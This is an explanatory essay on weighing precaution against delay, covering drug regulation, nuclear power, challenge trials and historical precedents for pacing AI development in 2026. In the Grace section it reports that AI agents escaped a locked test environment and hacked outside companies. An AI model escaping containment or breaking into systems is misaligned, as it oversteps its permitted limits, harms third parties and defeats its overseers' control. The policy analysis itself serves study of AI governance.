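Later critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to market conditions, but he had only fifteen years of data for his model, so its forecast is uncertain.

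His comparison with Britain is better evidence. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain the relative decline. Britain also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide, though less severely, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

The 1973 paper does not count injuries that the law prevented. Peltzman dealt with safety in a larger study, which compared the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide with the cost of two years' extra testing. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), the FDA was unlikely to produce an equally good study showing a net benefit. But any such comparison depends heavily on how often disasters would otherwise occur, which is hard to estimate from one famous disaster.

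Regulators can sometimes shorten delays without asking for less evidence. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff and review applications faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the faster reviews brought companies and patients a combined benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion. Shortening the queue for review is safer than shortening trials because it doesn't reduce the evidence about a drug's safety.

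### Nuclear power and the fuels used instead

Restrictions on nuclear power may have caused far more deaths than slower drug approval, because many countries burned more coal and gas instead. Korzekwa, who calls parts of his analysis speculative, thinks some countries have lost thousands of lives and tens of billions of dollars a year.

The figure of 13,200 American deaths from coal pollution in 2010 gives a rough idea of the scale. U.S. coal plants generated about 1,850 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, and a large reactor generates about 8 a year.

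13,200 ÷ 1,850 = about 7 deaths per terawatt-hour

7 × 8 = 56 deaths a year for each reactor's worth of coal power

A hundred more reactors could therefore have prevented up to 5,600 deaths in 2010. The true number would be lower because some reactors would have replaced gas, which is much cleaner than coal.

Estimates for the whole world are larger and less certain. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. In 2017 Peter Lang, an energy researcher, estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more if the industry had kept growing as it did in its early years. Lang assumed that reactors would have kept getting cheaper for decades, which nobody can verify.

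It is also hard to tell how much regulation contributed to the slowdown. Korzekwa blames safety rules for a tenfold increase in the cost of building American reactors. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies gained experience, until costs began to rise around 1970.

Hansen and Tickner put more weight on money and demand. American utilities had 191 reactors under construction or planned in September 1974. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities also cut back on coal plants, but they cut back more on reactors because reactors cost more to build.

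These explanations overlap. A safety rule that delays construction costs much more when interest rates are high, and public opposition can lead to both stricter rules and longer delays. Costs rose much less in France, which suggests that national policy mattered. But France also had a single state-owned utility building many similar reactors, so the comparison does not show how much safety rules added to American costs. In the earlier example, regulation would account for 1,400 deaths a year if it caused a quarter of the loss, and 4,200 if it caused three-quarters.

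Closing working reactors is a clearer test, because construction costs are no longer an issue. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, and closed the rest over the next twelve years. In 2019 the economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution from coal and gas was killing about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the policy would cause more deaths in four years than the 4,000 later cancer deaths projected for Chernobyl. The closures also removed a small risk of a serious accident and avoided some nuclear waste, but those benefits would have to be very large to justify the deaths.

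### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, so they need far fewer people and get results much sooner. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 kinds of germ. He thinks such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives. But nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several after ordinary trials.

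Researchers had reasons to be cautious about deliberately infecting volunteers with the virus. In 2020 doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Researchers would have chosen young, healthy volunteers, whose results might not show how well a vaccine protected old people. They also had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose, which took months. In Britain, researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021.

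A challenge trial would have shown sooner whether a vaccine worked, but regulators would still have wanted a large trial to look for side effects. Even Pfizer's main trial, in which about 22,000 people received the vaccine, would probably have missed a side effect as rare as the one in 1976.

Limited supply was an obstacle as well as ethical rules. Pfizer expected to have only about 50 million doses by the end of 2020, so earlier approval would have helped much less unless the company could also have made the vaccine sooner. Korzekwa also doubts that the manufacturers would have earned much more from a faster launch. Regulators acted unusually fast that year, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerating vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits. A month's delay could still have led to many deaths, but the ban on deliberate infection probably accounts for only part of that delay.

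### Why the two sides count different things

Hansen and Tickner count mistaken decisions, whereas Peltzman estimates the value of missing products. Suppose a regulator delays 20 new drugs for two years of testing. Nineteen are safe and would each save 50 lives a year. The tests reveal that the other would have killed 3,000 people before anyone noticed.

Lives lost to delay: 19 × 50 × 2 = 1,900

Lives saved by testing: 3,000

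The policy saves 1,100 lives, even though 19 of its 20 delays are needless. If each safe drug would save 100 lives a year instead, the delays would lead to 3,800 deaths and the policy would do more harm than good, but the number of needless delays would be the same. The number of false alarms therefore cannot show how much harm precaution does or whether that harm outweighs the benefit.

Victims of delay and of slow-acting hazards are both easy to overlook. A fair account would therefore start with every decision of one kind, such as all the drug applications in a decade, instead of the examples that either side prefers. It would measure harm prevented and benefits lost in the same unit, preferably years of healthy life, because a drug that gives a child sixty more years does more good than one that gives an old person six months. It would also include an estimate, with a wide range, for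 products that companies abandoned.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of unit. The 1976 swine flu vaccination looks reasonable compared with doing nothing, but poor compared with storing the vaccine. Strict drug testing looks much better when compared with no testing than with equally careful testing and a shorter queue. For nuclear power, the result depends on whether people would have burned coal or gas or used less electricity, and on how many of the unbuilt plants utilities would have cancelled anyway.

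## How far the historical cases can guide a new decision

There are historical precedents both for delaying a new technology and for deploying it quickly. Supporters of a pause cite the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and opponents cite inventions that people once feared for no good reason. Such comparisons can help, but there are few cases to choose from, and the ones people remember are not typical.

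### Why the known cases mislead

In most famous cases, something dramatic happened. Thomas Austin's rabbits are famous because they overran Australia, while hardly anyone remembers the roughly 90 earlier shipments that caused no invasion. Someone who knew only about Austin would greatly overestimate the danger of importing a few rabbits. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, complain that commentators on new technology usually turn to just two episodes, the wartime atomic bomb project and the Asilomar conference.

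Hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. People who had been told an ending thought it more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. Martin Szamatolski's 1923 letter blaming radium for the dial painters' illness now looks like an obvious warning, but he had little evidence at the time, and doctors were also blaming phosphorus and syphilis.

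Suppose officials receive 100 equally credible warnings and ignore them all, and 10 turn out to be right. Historians will write about those 10, and readers will wonder how anyone could have missed them. But officials who acted on every warning would have been wrong 90 times. That might still be the better policy if acting on a false warning does little harm, but nobody can tell whether it is from the 10 famous cases alone.

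Nobody can observe what would have happened had a past decision gone the other way. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the 1977 rules on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with building public trust and letting biotechnology thrive there. The city became a world centre of the industry, but it also had Harvard and MIT, and might have done as well with looser rules. Bloomington, Indiana, debated its own rules and did not become a comparable centre. Such comparisons are useful, but cities differ in too many ways for a single comparison to establish whether the rules helped.

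A technology that people dropped because it was not worth the money can look like one they gave up because it was dangerous. The United States spent about fifteen years trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have scattered radioactive material in a crash, and cancelled it in 1961. The bomber was also extremely expensive, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Anyone who counts every such cancellation as restraint will overestimate how readily people give up a dangerous technology that works.

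### What a clean record can prove

Even a fair sample of cases would reveal little about rare disasters. Suppose people have run *n* comparable experiments without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent probability *p* of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a risk as compatible with the record if that chance is at least 5 per cent, so the highest compatible risk satisfies:

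(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If *n* is fairly large, the solution is close to p = 3/n. With 60 cases, the upper limit is therefore 3 ÷ 60, or 5 per cent.

| Comparable cases without a catastrophe | Highest risk compatible with the record |
|---:|---:|
| 6 | 39 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1 million |

(The figure for 6 cases comes from the full equation, because the 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few.)

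These are upper limits rather than estimates, since people would also see sixty safe cases if the risk were zero. But sixty safe cases cannot rule out a risk that almost everyone would find unacceptable. Showing by experience alone that a risk was below Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million would take about a million comparable safe cases. Without that many, people would have to rely on theory, as the physicists did when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the air.

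The upper limit on the risk also depends on how many past technologies are comparable to the new one. If 60 new technologies have caused no global catastrophe but only six of them could have, the limit should be calculated from those six, which gives 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The calculation assumes that someone would be left to record a catastrophe. If the people on each of 1,000 planets ran 60 experiments, and each experiment had a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody on that planet, the populations of about 46 planets would survive (1,000 × 0.95⁶⁰). Historians on those planets would find 60 experiments and no catastrophes, just as they would if the experiments had been perfectly safe.

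The historical record can't include a disaster that left no one to record it. Writers on extinction call this gap an *anthropic shadow*. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount their own survival as evidence that an experiment was safe, since many more planets would have survivors if such experiments were safe. People can look for evidence that depends less on their own survival, such as near misses, smaller disasters, or the Moon's long exposure to cosmic rays, which the Brookhaven committee considered.

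### Neustadt and May's list of likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt, who had studied the 1976 swine flu vaccination, and the historian Ernest May proposed a more careful way to use precedents. They advised officials first to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They then wanted officials to write down how the old case resembles the new one and how it differs before drawing any lesson from it.

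The swine flu decision shows how this works. Officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind.

- **Known:** the virus had spread among recruits at Fort Dix, and one had died.
- **Unclear:** whether it would spread outside the camp.
- **Presumed:** that a pandemic was due, because influenza epidemics seemed to come about every eleven years.
- **Likenesses to 1918:** the virus was similar, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it.
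- **Differences from 1918:** doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza, no world war was moving crowded troops between continents, and there had been only one outbreak.

This list could not have shown that no pandemic was coming, but it would have made 1918 look less like a forecast.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what they called "Alexander's question". Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers in 1976, asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds about preparing for mass vaccination. If officials had agreed on an answer in March, they might have noticed by October that eight months without a second outbreak was such evidence.

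The method does not show how much each difference matters. Two people could write identical lists and still disagree about whether antibiotics made a repeat of the 1918 pandemic impossible, though they would at least know what they disagreed about.

### Maas's search for restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to correct the bias towards famous cases by looking for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on a longer working list. The examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most.

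Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they notice weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when officials had worried about its risks or about breaking a treaty. People probably make both this mistake and the opposite one, which is to treat every unprofitable project as restraint.

Many of Maas's examples are weak evidence that people can deliberately restrain themselves. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but early batteries were also heavy and gave a short range. Maas also lists Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication.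 The United States launched such needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made further launches unnecessary. Maas does warn that motives are hard to separate.

The nuclear programmes are the best evidence on the list, because a working bomb was plainly possible and valuable to a government. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so if Maas's count is right, roughly three-quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is an impressive record for limiting the spread of a weapon, but it would be a poor one for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe if a single country built it. If ten countries each independently had a 75 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰).

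Maas does not claim that restraint in AI development would be easy. Past developers gave up a project more readily when it was long and uncertain, earned nothing until it was finished, and belonged to a single institution. Several companies are developing AI, and they can sell each improved model along the way.

### Loke's six cases of self-governance

Jia Yuan Loke searched for a narrower kind of case, in which scientists or companies limited a risk to other people with little government involvement. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, began with 20 leads and spent an hour or two on each. The scores measured how far private groups led the effort, whether it concerned harm to third parties, and whether it involved a technology. Six cases were similar enough to AI and had enough information to examine further:

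- the physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret in 1939 and 1940
- the recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference
- biology journals' attempts to restrict research that could help someone make a weapon
- efforts by synthetic biologists to agree on rules for their field
- companies that make DNA to order and agreed to screen customers and orders
- efforts by nanotechnology companies

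Loke thinks such efforts are more likely when the risk is already prominent, the field is small, governments might step in, leading scientists support the effort, and journals or large customers can put pressure on others. The DNA companies met several of these conditions. Four firms controlled 80 per cent of the market, and large drug companies pressed them to screen orders. The American government later issued its own standard, which was weaker than either of the private ones.

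Loke acknowledges that the scores were subjective and that most of the cases came from biology. The search also covered only efforts that took place, so it could not show how often people in a small field with a prominent risk made no effort at all. The synthetic biology and nanotechnology cases help a little, because both efforts failed. Synthetic biologists had no support from journals or large customers, and the risks of nanotechnology were less prominent.

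### Grace's comparison of Asilomar with AI safety work

Grace used a single case, Asilomar, but compared it with AI much more systematically. In 2015 she asked whether Asilomar shared six features that seemed to make AI safety work unlikely to succeed. If it did, those features would be a weaker reason to give up on that work.

| Feature | Asilomar | AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is new | Partly; it resembled the danger from introduced species | More so |
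| Few respected scientists are worried | No; leading biologists organised the response | More so; AI researchers seldom led it |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The solution is useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| People act at least fifteen years ahead | No; scientists were ready to do the experiments | Yes |

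She concluded that Asilomar was a fairly good comparison in most respects. The largest difference was timing, since the biologists were dealing with experiments they already planned to run.

That difference had largely disappeared by 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The incident did limited damage, so developers could also learn from it. Many AI researchers were now openly worried. Asilomar had become a closer precedent on Grace's six features than it was when she wrote.

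But the list leaves out money and competition, which Grace discusses elsewhere in her study. No company was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974, whereas AI companies in 2026 had a lot to lose by stopping.

### Precedents in the dispute over the 2023 pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, citing human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

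These examples show that people sometimes stop, but most of the activities earned very little money, so stopping was easier than it would be for companies with a popular product. Eugenics is an especially poor precedent for acting in advance, because governments forcibly sterilised people for decades before they gave it up. The rules against changing inheritable genes did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

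Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked the letter by imagining the Catholic Church calling for a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. The joke makes the fair point that powerful people may call a technology dangerous because it threatens their own position. But printing spread over decades, and no printer had reason to think that a press might act on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. The analogy works only if AI has no such dangers, which the two sides disputed.

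Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, later raised a better objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones.

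The 1974 moratorium partly supports his objection, since biologists learned little about the hazards while it lasted. But they used it to agree on rules, and the 2023 letter asked laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety standards. Such standards might have been useful by 2026 even if researchers had learned nothing from the experiments of 2023.

### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted the effort to be international. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.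 Their request is closer to Szilárd's attempts to arrange a system for withholding papers than to the 1974 moratorium.

In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the gene scientists' example and described a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that all the AI companies would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by continuing, no matter what the others do. The biologists of 1974 had a milder version of this problem, since a scientist who waited might lose credit for a discovery but not a company.

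In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees at every leading AI company, and mentioned as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because banks admit supervisors only when the government requires it. He instead compares the plan with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that Enron paid well and that failed to stop fraud there. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and expects that many would hope for a much better-paid job at the company they were checking.

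American steamboats are a better precedent than either, because the same industry tried both systems. The 1838 Act, under which boat owners paid the inspectors, had no significant effect. The federal inspection service of 1852 coincided with a large fall in deaths. This supports Karpf's view that inspectors need government authority and independent pay. But boiler inspectors could rely on a pressure test, and nobody has such a simple test for an AI model, so a government inspector might still miss the danger.

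In November, Amodei moved some way towards his critics by proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing development at the frontier. He still considers a full pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

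Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the measures are far too weak. He had compared the September plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

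The numbers partly support him. Häggström supposes that AI would need six more generations after it began to improve itself rapidly, an assumption he considers optimistic.

- Anthropic's own wait: 6 × 14 = 84 days
- The wait Amodei proposes for the law: 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days

In September, Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The proposed law might gain about a year, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would gain far less. Even these totals are probably too high, because staff could keep using older models to improve the next one while they waited.

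David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects from the other side, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline AI companies and opposes a system of official approval. The steamboat and radium cases are discouraging precedents, because many steamboat owners could not pay damages and many radium painters fell ill after their right to sue had expired. Liability could still work for incidents like the one in July, because large AI companies can pay for ordinary accidents and a hacked company may quickly learn who was responsible. It would be of little use after a catastrophe larger than any company could pay for.

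Some people who want to stop AI development altogether use a nuclear analogy. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago stadium in 1942. The reactor had no containment building. Fermi let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, and then shut it down. He had predicted this behaviour and knew how much further he could safely go. The essay argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well, so inspectors and rulebooks would not make those systems safe.

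The difference in understanding is real, but surgeons, steamboat engineers and radiologists also worked without good theories, and society recovered from their mistakes. The argument for a halt therefore needs the further premise that the first serious mistake with AI may be impossible to recover from. Fermi's reactor cannot support that premise, because the worst accident there would have been local.

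### Five tests of the analogies

The table compares these cases with AI on the features most likely to affect whether the same approach would work.

| Case | Speed | Number of actors | Money at stake | Can people measure the risk? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2026 | New models within months | A few leading companies, in rival countries | Enormous | Only partly | Yes for small incidents, perhaps not for a catastrophe |
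| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | New methods spread within a year or two | A small field of scientists | Little at first | Not then; much better by 1977 | Not if an organism spread |
| Printing press | Decades | Many printers | Moderate | Poorly | Partly, as societies adapted |
| Chicago reactor, 1942 | Minutes once it was running | One team | None directly | Yes | Not fully, but the harm would be local |
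| Bank supervision | Usually slow, but a bank can fail in days | Many banks | Very large | Fairly well | Usually, at great expense |

Almost every precedent is hard to apply to AI because AI changes so quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that four years earlier, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The American policy on dangerous pathogen research requires a review only every four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

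Loke cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought the small size of the recombinant DNA field had made agreement easier. AI is a huge field, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the number of actors is a smaller obstacle than the size of the field suggests. The harder problem is that these companies are in rival countries. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". The nuclear physicists of 1939 also worked in rival countries, which makes them a closer precedent in this respect than the biologists of 1974.

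### If no case fits

None of these cases matches AI on all five tests, but a case can still help answer one question even if other things differ. The recombinant DNA case is a useful guide to acting before anyone can measure a risk, while the steamboat case is more useful for deciding who should pay inspectors.

Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend comparing several cases. They choose nuclear weapons, which raise questions about national security, biotechnology, which raises questions about local communities, and forensic technologies in American courts, which raise questions about individual rights. They also find the differences between these cases and AI useful, because each one shows where an old policy would need to change.

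Their nuclear case also shows a danger of secrecy that people debating AI might overlook. In 1946 Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery. Officials later used the secrecy system against scientists who criticised nuclear policy, and often denied the scientists' lawyers access to the evidence. Requiring AI companies to keep dangerous methods secret could prevent some misuse, but critics would need a way to challenge the government's decisions.

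A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. The 1974 moratorium shows that scientists will sometimes pause promising work voluntarily, and the case of the radium painters shows that companies don't always notice when their products are killing people.

A sweeping claim needs far more evidence than a narrow one. Aidinoff and Kaiser state that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. All three of their cases fit this claim, but even if self-policing succeeded 37 per cent of the time, three failures in a row would still occur a quarter of the time (0.63³). Their advice to involve outsiders may well be right, but it rests more on their explanation of why experts overlook other people's interests than on the number of cases.
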